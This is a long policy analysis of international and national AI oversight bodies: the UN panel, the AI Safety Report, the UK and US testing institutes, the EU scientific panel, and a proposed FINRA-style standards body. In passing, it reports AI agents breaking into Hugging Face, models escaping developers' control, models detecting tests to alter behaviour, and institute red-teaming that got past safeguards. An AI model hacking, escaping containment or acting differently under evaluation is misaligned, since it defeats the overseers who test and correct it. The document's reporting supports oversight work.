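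Gill also helps run the UN's diplomacy on AI. Goldberg interviewed him for *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* before a special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados hosted in November 2026. Gill said concern about AI models hacking into websites had prompted the summit. He was therefore encouraging governments to respond to such attacks while also coordinating support for a scientific panel that had just assessed one.

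Nothing here shows that Gill influenced the panel's conclusions, and the panel has said that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. But a secretariat can affect a report without changing its wording, for instance by deciding which meetings to fund or which experts to invite. Tucker and his co-authors therefore proposed clearly separating the secretariat from the scientific work. They also wanted donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money would be tied to a particular report.

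The September announcement answered one of their questions by ruling out any UN approval of the panel's findings. It did not give donation figures, list members' interests or explain how members settle disagreements. Governments that support the panel share several of its critics' concerns. Britain asked the panel in February to publish its working procedures. In June the European Union asked how the panel would reflect disagreements in its reports and how it managed conflicts of interest, given many members' ties to technology companies, AI labs or national research institutes.

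### Disclosure rules elsewhere

Tucker and his co-authors compare the panel with three other bodies. The table adds the ozone panels, whose members are also often close to the industry they assess.

| Body | How it handles members' interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Publishes individual declarations in a searchable database |
| World Health Organization | Discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports |
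| IPCC | Collects confidential declarations, which a standing committee reviews |
| Ozone panels | Publish yearly declarations; a member may withhold a commercial secret but must then stay out of related discussions |
| UN AI panel | Published no individual declarations in its preliminary report |

The IPCC does not publish individual conflict-of-interest declarations either, so publication alone is not a fair test of whether the AI panel meets normal standards. But an IPCC committee does read them. Without publication or an independent check, outsiders cannot know whether anyone has looked at a conflict.

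Like the IPCC, the AI panel assesses research and makes no binding decisions. But its conclusions affect fewer companies, and those companies are easier to name. Its September brief concerned the conduct of one developer, and a panel member who worked for that developer or a rival would have had an obvious interest in the result. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates particular firms' drugs, is a better model than the IPCC for this kind of work.

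Publishing members' industry ties would not be enough, because a reader who learned that a member worked for one of OpenAI's competitors would still not know whether that member had helped write the brief. The critics therefore also asked for a standing committee and rules on when a member must withdraw. The panel would lose some expertise under such rules, because companies fund much of AI research. On the ozone panels, members' industry ties caused more trouble over individual methyl bromide requests than in general studies. An AI panel could therefore let company scientists work on general trends and keep them out of briefs about their employers or direct competitors.

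### How the Safety Report gets written

Governments set up the Safety Report less formally than the UN panel. Leaders at the 2023 summit gave it its mandate, and nobody has to vote on its authors. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025, and the second full edition in February 2026, shortly before a summit in India.

Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria led the writing of the 2026 edition. They worked under Bengio with a team of more than 30. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The team then sent a combined draft to senior researchers, representatives of companies and civil society, and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The company reviewers came from 18 firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

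The writers considered the comments and accepted them "where appropriate". Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report, but he and the writers jointly had full discretion over its content, so they could keep a finding that a government's nominee or a company disliked. But readers have to trust a small team to treat objections fairly. The IPCC publishes its authors' replies to comments, so readers can check them. The 2026 Safety Report names the organisations that reviewed it, but doesn't show what OpenAI asked the writers to change or whether they agreed.

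The governments of 29 countries made nominations, including Britain, China, India, Saudi Arabia, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and Ukraine, as did the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, is not among them.

Nominating an adviser does not mean endorsing the report. The advisers gave only technical feedback, and the text carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, the individual writers or any supporting government. The clearest political support came from Britain and India, whose ministers wrote forewords. The Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used his foreword to link AI safety with fair access to computing power and data.

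Besides contributing a foreword, Britain owns the report's copyright, and its AI Security Institute employs nine of the 14 secretariat staff named in the report. The other five work for Mila, the Quebec institute with which Bengio is affiliated. This arrangement has let the writers work without negotiating every decision with dozens of governments, but it makes the project depend heavily on Britain. If the British government lost interest, it could withdraw its staff without asking anyone else.

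The 2026 International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise with the most capable models. It dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. It used scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies expert predictions, to give policymakers a clearer picture of the future. The report says that progress before 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or speed up dramatically. Listing all three possibilities reports the disagreement honestly, but ministers still have to decide which one to prepare for.

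The two assessments overlap in people and ideas. Besides Bengio, at least two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must act before the evidence is complete. If the two groups reach the same conclusion, governments should not treat it as two fully independent findings.

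### How much say governments should have

In April 2025, before the UN had settled the panel's design, Morse and colleagues argued for more government involvement. They thought governments would more readily publicise and act on a report they had helped approve. They proposed a council of 40 countries, which the General Assembly would elect for three years. The council would approve the choice of 15 to 20 experts and vote on their annual report.

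Their plan avoids the single-country veto that has troubled the IPCC. The experts' wording would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. If all 40 countries voted, a change would need 27 votes, so 14 countries could prevent it. A country that lost the vote could record its dissent in a footnote. Approving the whole report would also take two-thirds if consensus failed, so 14 countries could block it. Blocking would still be much harder than at the IPCC, where eight governments were enough to prevent agreement on a timetable in October 2026.

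Their proposal was also stricter about industry. It would bar current employees of companies and governments from the main expert committee, along with anyone earning substantial consulting fees from them. Each working group could include up to three people with industry ties, and companies could advise the experts through a separate council. The panel the UN created lets employees of technology companies, but not governments, have a say over the text.

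This plan would largely avoid the delay that is the usual argument against involving governments. Working groups could publish reports on urgent subjects as preliminary drafts without asking the council. The panel could still have released something like its September brief within ten weeks, and governments would have voted only on the annual report.

Oweke is less definite. In his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, he argues that too much government involvement damages a panel's scientific credibility, but that complete isolation can make its findings irrelevant to policy. He also acknowledges that politics has made approval at the IPCC increasingly difficult. During the UN negotiations, developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a limited channel for governments to give the panel administrative guidance. Richer countries opposed any channel that might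 let governments influence the panel.

The negotiators could not agree on detailed rules, so they then adopted a vague resolution. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a meeting of all member governments decides how to handle conflicts of interest, disagreements and the approval of reports. The UN resolution did not specify who should settle these matters for the AI panel or how. The gaps that Tucker and his co-authors found in July therefore result partly from governments' failure to agree a year earlier. The resolution could have included disclosure rules and still kept governments away from the text of the panel's reports.

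The best argument for less government involvement is that an expert panel sometimes has to report what a powerful country or company would rather keep quiet. The United States voted against the panel, and seven months later the panel published a brief giving a critical account of an incident at an American company. If governments had needed to approve the brief, American diplomats would have had a reason to contest its wording, and other countries might have made concessions in exchange for something unrelated to AI.

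Government approval would also achieve less for AI than it has for climate change. IPCC summaries are useful partly because governments that have accepted the facts then negotiate under a climate treaty. Frontier AI has no comparable treaty, and the Global Dialogue is only a forum for discussion. Approval by other countries would not commit the United States to the findings either. For now, the loss of speed and candour would probably outweigh the benefit.

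Governments could have a useful role without a vote. The panel could send them a draft of its annual report, publish their comments and explain in writing why it accepted or rejected each one. Small countries could then point out where the panel had ignored their circumstances, and readers could see whether a large country had tried to weaken a conclusion. This process would also suit the developing countries that asked the panel in June for "concrete and actionable recommendations". The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, but it could tell them which evidence is relevant to their choices.

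Governments can change who writes the text even though they don't control it. All 40 terms end on 11 February 2029, so the General Assembly will be able to choose an entirely new panel at once. Staggered terms would have limited it to filling a few places at a time. The present members are due to publish their first full annual report for the next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. They will then have less than two years to build a reputation that would make governments reluctant to replace them all.

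## Public AI bodies in the UK, the United States and the European Union

The UN panel and the Safety Report rely mostly on other people's research. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test frontier models directly, often before release, but they cannot force companies to hand models over. The European Union can, and in 2026 it appointed a panel of scientists to advise on using that power.

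| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office and its scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute; part of the technology ministry | No statute; part of the Commerce Department | The AI Act of 2024 |
| Access to models | Agreements with companies | Agreements with companies | Power to demand information and evaluate models |
| Who can redirect it | Ministers | The commerce secretary and the White House | The European Commission, within the limits of the Act |
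| Power over a release | None | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model; the panel only advises |

### What the two institutes test

Britain set up an AI taskforce in mid-2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. Its staff ask models the questions that someone making a biological or chemical weapon would need answered, set them hacking exercises, and study whether models could escape human control. They also try to get past the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. In December 2025 the institute reported that it had succeeded with every system it had tested. The safeguards were improving, however. Its experts took about ten minutes to find a general way past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

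The American institute dates from the same month as the British one and does similar work. It has had three names and is best known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model is able to do even where it would normally refuse. They test for this because someone may later get round the safeguards. The testers do some of this work on classified systems, with specialists from other agencies.

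### Access by agreement

Leading companies agreed at the 2023 summit to let governments test models before release, but the agreement was not legally binding. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not given the British institute access to their forthcoming models. Cooperation improved that August, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute. The two institutes also jointly tested a model from each company before its release.

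The American institute later renegotiated its agreements to fit directives from the commerce secretary and the White House, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026. President Trump's executive order of 2 June kept government access to models voluntary. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance.

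### New names and new priorities

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse of AI.

That June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed "safety" from the American body's name too. Officials said the change reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The Center also began to assess foreign competitors, comparing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey malicious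 instructions as agents running on the American models. In 2026 the Center changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI.

Testing for dangerous capabilities continued under all these names. But a minister could drop a subject such as bias by press release, because no law specified what either institute had to study.

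### The Center's troubles in 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the Center's director. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Center's parent agency, has also been the Center's acting director.

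In May the Commerce Department also removed details of the new testing agreements from its website without explanation, and in June the administration stopped the Center from publishing its assessments of models. This was probably more damaging than the change of directors, because a tester that cannot block a release has to publish its findings to embarrass a company or warn its customers.

The Center had little influence inside the government either. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department's decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The Center seems to have tested the model only days before the decision, with little effect on it. Making the Center permanent by statute might not have changed this, since a president's advisers can ignore a permanent agency just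 as easily.

In November the White House was said to have gone further by asking the Center's officials to report informally to one of its offices (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). The story relies on two unnamed former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the Center. Critics fear that political staff will alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the Center more prominence and money, which could happen even if the critics are right.

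### Money and staff

The British institute also has no statute, but it has far more money and staff. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its budget at about £66 million a year and says the government awarded it £240 million in 2025. The American Center gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press describes as about one-eighth of the British figure. Transformer puts the gap at nearly sixfold because it includes a government loan worth $5 million a year in the Center's funding. It also reports that the British institute has more than three times the Center's staff.

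In October 2026 the British government promised its institute another £120 million. The Treasury said the money was for developing standards, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. That would move the institute from testing models towards writing requirements for them, although companies would have no legal duty to comply.

Ministers also gave some related work to new bodies. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the same Budget set aside £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. The Budget also provided £100 million for a biosecurity lab. *Budget Bytes*, by the trade association techUK, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab up to £200 million in model access and credits, twice what the government is paying. The lab will not judge the two companies, but the gift makes the government more dependent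 on firms whose models its own institute tests.

The comparison suggests that political support has mattered more than legal status. British governments of both main parties have wanted the institute to grow, but a future chancellor who disagreed could cut its funding in a single Budget.

### Attempts to pass a statute

Kyle said in November 2024 that he would legislate to turn the British institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. The government has not introduced such a bill.

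American lawmakers have made more progress. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that senators from both parties reintroduced a bill in February 2026 to make the Center permanent. The House science committee unanimously approved a similar bill in June. It would give the Center $20 million a year, though its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the Center needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He and the Democrat Lori Trahan had proposed the larger sum in their draft Great American AI Act, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Most Democrats disliked the draft's limits on state AI laws. The draft would also have the Center license private auditors, and other plans would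 build an industry-funded supervisor around the Center.

By late November, none of these proposals had become law. Any bill Congress does not pass this year lapses in January 2027, when Democrats take over the majority (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

A statute would make the Center harder to abolish and might help it recruit. But the House bill would leave the Center in the Commerce Department for now and would not oblige companies to submit models. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from the campaign group ControlAI, goes much further and proposes an agency outside the department, with commissioners on staggered terms, fees from the industry and the power to license large training runs. But after *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss those commissioners at will.

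### What informality has allowed

When Ian Hogarth took charge of the British taskforce in June 2023, the department had one full-time frontier AI researcher. He recruited a research team within months, much faster than Parliament could have created an agency. The institute could also revise its tests as models changed, without asking anyone to amend a list of duties.

Companies may be more willing to give a model without safeguards to a tester that cannot fine them. They also get free help from specialists who are hard to hire. Transformer found that the safety documents for recent OpenAI and Anthropic models list several weaknesses that the British institute discovered, but none from the American Center.

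Still, nobody has shown that legal powers would end this cooperation. Drug companies give large amounts of confidential data to regulators that can keep a product off the market, because they cannot sell the drug otherwise.

### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, with stricter duties for models that pose a "systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Commission's powers to enforce them began in August 2026. Two months earlier, it appointed a scientific panel to advise the office (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

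*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* limits the panel to 60 experts, whom the European Commission chooses from applicants to a public call. If enough qualified candidates apply, each EU country must have one to three members, as must Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Nationals of these countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats.

Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, criticised these quotas in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), before the Commission chose the members. He wrote that national governments had pressed for the quotas, and he doubted that a country as small as Malta or Cyprus could supply a specialist in the most advanced models. The Commission's published membership list suggests the quotas did less harm than he feared. All 27 EU countries have a member, but the Commission also filled 11 of the 12 places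 open to people from further afield. Those members include Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, who is now involved in all three main international assessments of AI risk. Some of the Europeans also specialise in the most advanced models, including Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of the testing group Apollo Research.

Members may not work for an AI developer, or have a contract with one that could affect their judgement. They must declare their own interests and any relevant interests of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. These rules are stricter than the UN panel's, which let technology companies' employees serve. However, the ban on contracts does not mention the experts' employers, so someone whose organisation tests models for a developer could apparently qualify, though they would have to declare the connection.

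The panel is less independent of the Commission. The Commission appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. The AI Office helps run the secretariat, and the secretariat must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. All members' two-year terms end at the same time. Until then members have some protection, because the regulation allows dismissal for breaking its conditions on matters such as independence and confidentiality, and does not list disagreement as a reason.

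### From a concern to a qualified alert

The panel's strongest tool is a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular model. The regulation and artificialintelligenceact.eu's explainer *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describe how these alerts work.

1. A member suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.
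2. Members gather evidence. Three of them can ask for a hearing with outsiders. If they need a company's documents, a third of the panel (20 of the 60) can ask the Commission to request them. The AI Office may refuse, for instance if it thinks the data would not be secure.
3. The panel votes. An alert needs a majority of all the members, which is 31.
4. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure channel, with its reasons and the relevant facts.
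5. The Commission may then question the company, evaluate the model or classify it as a systemic risk, which brings duties such as reporting serious incidents. It can also require the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, and fine a company that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission does not have to act on an alert, and it can use the same powers without one. An alert therefore matters most when the AI Office has missed a danger or would rather not act, but it is also hardest to produce then. Members may start work on an alert without being asked, but the regulation provides pay only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so an expert who thinks the office is wrong has to make the case unpaid and then persuade 30 colleagues.

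No qualified alert from the EU's AI Act scientific panel had become public by early December 2026. The European Commission's account of the panel's 23 November meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, mentions none. The Commission may withhold confidential material, so the panel could have issued an alert that was not published.

The panel has influenced enforcement more quietly. On 9 October it held a special meeting about models that had escaped their developers' control. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked the companies to list every case in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result.

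### Who writes Europe's technical standards

The scientific panel concentrates on general-purpose models. For "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, the Act sets general requirements, for example that systems must be accurate and allow human oversight. A different group of experts writes the details, working through CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. Companies do not have to follow these standards, but once the Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it, a company that complies with it is legally presumed to have met the corresponding part of the Act.

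National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, send delegates to the joint committee that writes the AI standards and vote on the drafts. Most of the drafters are volunteers whose employers pay for their time, which favours large companies. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part through European associations but have no vote.

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of the committee. It found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies and only 9% came from civil society. These membership figures do not show who decided the wording. Engineers from industry also filled the ozone treaty's technical committees, with good results in most cases. The European committee has a harder task, however, because it has to decide matters on which engineers have no special authority, such as how much bias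 in a hiring system is acceptable.

In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by 30 April 2025. The committee missed that date, and CEN and CENELEC later aimed for the end of 2026. Parliament and governments did not agree the final text of the Act until 2024, so the committee began writing standards for a law that was still changing. Existing international standards were also of limited use, because they mainly help an organisation manage its own risks, whereas the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and rights. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to let some late drafts skip a final vote.

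The delay in standards helped to postpone the law's high-risk duties, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, arguing that companies could not be expected to comply without standards. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates.

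Postponement was avoidable even without the standards. Companies could have shown compliance in other ways, and the Act lets the Commission write its own specifications if standards are late. More than 40 chief executives of European companies had already asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. Companies with delegates on the committee had little reason to hurry it, though there is no evidence that those delegates deliberately slowed it.

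The EU used a faster method for general-purpose models. In 2024 the AI Office appointed independent experts, including Bengio, to draft a code of practice. They consulted companies, academics and campaigners, and finished in about ten months. The chairs could settle disagreements themselves instead of waiting for national delegations to reach a consensus. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

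CEN and CENELEC are permanent members of the Commission's Advisory Forum, a separate body for industry, academics and civil society, according to Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti*. The Commission can therefore hear from both the standards bodies and the scientific panel, but the panel's scientists cannot vote on the standards.

### Legal powers and technical access

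The British institute can probably learn more about an unreleased model than the Commission, but it has less power to act on what it finds. A company that dislikes its conclusions may release the model anyway or cooperate less next time. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can also limit the access of the private evaluators they invite, or stop using them.

The terms of access matter more as companies sell AI agents that act on their own. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the booking was right, so they could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. To catch such a mistake, a tester needs a record of every step, and a voluntary agreement lets the company decide whether to provide one.

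The Commission can demand such records, but its officials have to know what to ask for. The panel questioned OpenAI and Anthropic at least about three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Even complete access may not be enough. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* warns that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, a problem an inspector cannot solve just by reading their training records.

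A bill introduced in the US House on 10 November would give the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, both legal powers and technical access to AI models. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the agency 30 days to examine a powerful model before release, and that this could be extended by another 30. A company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline. The agency already has the security clearances that private testers lack, but it works in secret, so the public might learn even less from it than from the Center, which has stopped publishing.

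The EU already has the legal powers but needs more technical skill. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts, including members of the scientific panel, to evaluate a model on its behalf. The AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be, and published the results in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Many of the best candidates work for groups whose access to models depends on developers' agreement, and those groups could lose that access if their staff helped the Commission build a case against a developer.

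## The proposed industry-funded AI standards body in the United States

In 2026 several technology executives, and reportedly the Treasury secretary, backed a proposal for a private body that would test AI companies' models and write rules for them. The companies would fund the body, and a government agency would supervise it. The proposal is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. It is an alternative to both the small federal testing centre and a new agency whose heads a president could dismiss.

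### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces an industry's rules under a government supervisor. Congress first allowed such a body for brokers in 1938. FINRA took its present form in 2007 and has more than 3,000 member firms.

A brokerage that deals with the public has to join FINRA, so it cannot escape the rules by resigning. Members fund FINRA through fees. According to Mark Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and a public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. FINRA's staff examine the firms, and it can fine or expel those that break the rules.

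The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval, and the SEC can add to them or delete them. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing.

### From an April proposal to the White House

Thomas, a law graduate who has worked in the White House budget office, proposed a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI in April 2026. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal regulation. Google's plan adopted the structure of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) for a body called "FARO".

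The idea became prominent on 14 July, when *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Demis Hassabis, called for a "Standards Body" funded mostly by industry. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, so his own company would be a member. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

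Hassabis wants tests for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards. The body would update the tests perhaps every three months. It would develop them with the companies at first, then write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train models to pass them. He also suggests the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

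*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that two rival executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, called the plan "thoughtful", and that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation. Yoshua Bengio wanted a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a government agency more like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

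Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator under the SEC. In June the government had used export controls against Anthropic, which then temporarily disabled two models, and had pressed OpenAI to change a model before releasing it. Both companies thought these actions were excessive. The Treasury plan would give them more certainty, and would give Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks a part in setting the standards. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which carries the Bloomberg report, does not specify what the regulator would test, who would pay for it or how the SEC would oversee privately held companies. Trump had not yet reviewed the plan.

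### The accord and the midterms

In September, Trump chose a much weaker arrangement, a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence that he signed with executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an external auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee both. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and states only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

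The accord lacks the features that give FINRA its power. Companies can stay out or leave, they choose and pay their own auditors, and no government agency approves the rules or punishes violations. Participating companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring thinks may create antitrust problems. Private plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development. A statute creating a self-regulatory organization could exempt such meetings from antitrust law.

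The administration had not publicly adopted the Treasury plan by early December, but it could still return to the idea. In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversaw FINRA when he chaired the SEC. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that Clayton has held up finance as an example because regulators there worked out risk models with the industry. His group has no announced role in enforcing the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in mid-October the group began work and told AI companies to report incidents. Its own report is therefore due around February 2027.

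A compulsory self-regulatory organization needs an act of Congress. After November's elections, the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a bill supported by every Democrat would still need four Republicans. *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (Wiblin) explains that overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, which would mean winning over 11 Republican senators and about 31 representatives.

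Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, but he is less likely to veto a plan from his own Treasury than a licensing agency. The Democrats may be the greater obstacle. Elizabeth Warren, their senior member on the Senate committee that oversees the SEC, has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring brokerages over investors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) found no consensus in Congress on the core of an AI law or on whether it should override state laws.

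### Thomas's design

Hassabis left most of the institutional details open, and Thomas fills in many of them. Membership would be compulsory for any organisation maintaining a model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Only a handful of models on the market exceed the proposed threshold. The supervisor would update it and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. Thomas would not let the SRO set its own threshold, because existing members could use it to burden competitors or keep them from voting.

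Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. All the members would elect the industry governors together, to stop any one company from using its seat to push rules that hurt its rivals. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independent ones. The supervisor's only role in the selection would be the power to veto it.

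These voting rules give the industry more influence than its share of seats alone would. On a board with FINRA's numbers, a candidate would need seven of the 12 independent votes and six of the 10 industry votes, so five industry governors could block anyone they thought too strict. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, and this procedure would probably produce them, but it would also favour candidates who had never come into conflict with a developer. Elections would also do little to reduce the influence of individual companies. FINRA's ten industry governors represent thousands of firms, whereas an AI body might have fewer than ten members, and Thomas accepts that each founding developer may need its own seat at first.

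The supervisor could tell the SRO to propose a rule on a particular subject by a legal deadline. If the SRO missed the deadline or proposed something inadequate, the supervisor could impose its own rule. For example, the supervisor might want limits on agents that can copy themselves to other computers. The companies would have an incentive to draft a workable rule in time, because they would otherwise risk one written by officials who know less about their systems. Without that threat, Thomas expects an SRO to write only the minimum the law requires.

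The SRO's staff would audit developers throughout training and use. Even models meant only for internal use would have to pass safety tests. Most disputes would end in an agreement on how to fix the problem. A company that still objected could appeal to the SRO's board, then the supervisor, then a federal court. The SRO would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and the supervisor would handle large fines and suspensions.

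Thomas would fund the body through a levy on companies that sell computing power, set as a percentage of computing expenditure within limits fixed by law. These companies would pass the cost on to everyone who uses AI, so no developer could threaten to withhold the money. Google would still pay a noticeable share, however, because it both builds frontier models and sells computing power. The body would need a lot of money to hire good AI engineers. Thomas estimates that each costs roughly $1 million a year, so the entire budget of the government's own testing centre would pay for ten.

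Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote on them. If anyone can download a model's weights, the American companies that deploy it would be responsible for complying, since its developer may have no reason to cooperate. Thomas admits that a determined individual could still obtain a banned model.

### Whether a private board can be independent

Thomas reads *Trump v. Slaughter* as allowing a president to dismiss the heads of any agency that might supervise the SRO, so he thinks the choice of agency would not make the supervisor more independent. He looks for independence in the SRO's board instead, because its members would hold office in a private non-profit organisation and a president has no power to dismiss them.

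This would protect some of the work, because a private body with its own income could continue testing and, unlike the federal testing centre, would not lose its director whenever the White House objected. But Thomas does not discuss whether the body could publish its findings without the supervisor's consent, and a president could do a great deal of damage by blocking publication.

Most of the other important decisions would still need the agreement of someone the president can dismiss. In Thomas's design, the supervisor approves every rule and the budget, hears appeals, sets the membership threshold and can punish the SRO itself. A president who wanted weaker rules could leave the board alone and have the supervisor reject whatever it proposed. One who wanted to punish a particular company could use the supervisor's own enforcement powers. Thomas would require public comment, written reasons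 and court review for the supervisor's rules. Those protections would slow an attempt to repeal an existing rule, but would help much less in getting a new one approved.

This weakness is worse for AI because tests of AI systems go out of date quickly. If the SRO revised its tests every three months, as Hassabis suggests, the supervisor could reject the revisions four times a year. The supervisor could instead approve a general rule and let the SRO's staff change individual tests, but a company that failed one might then argue in court that a private body had made the real decision.

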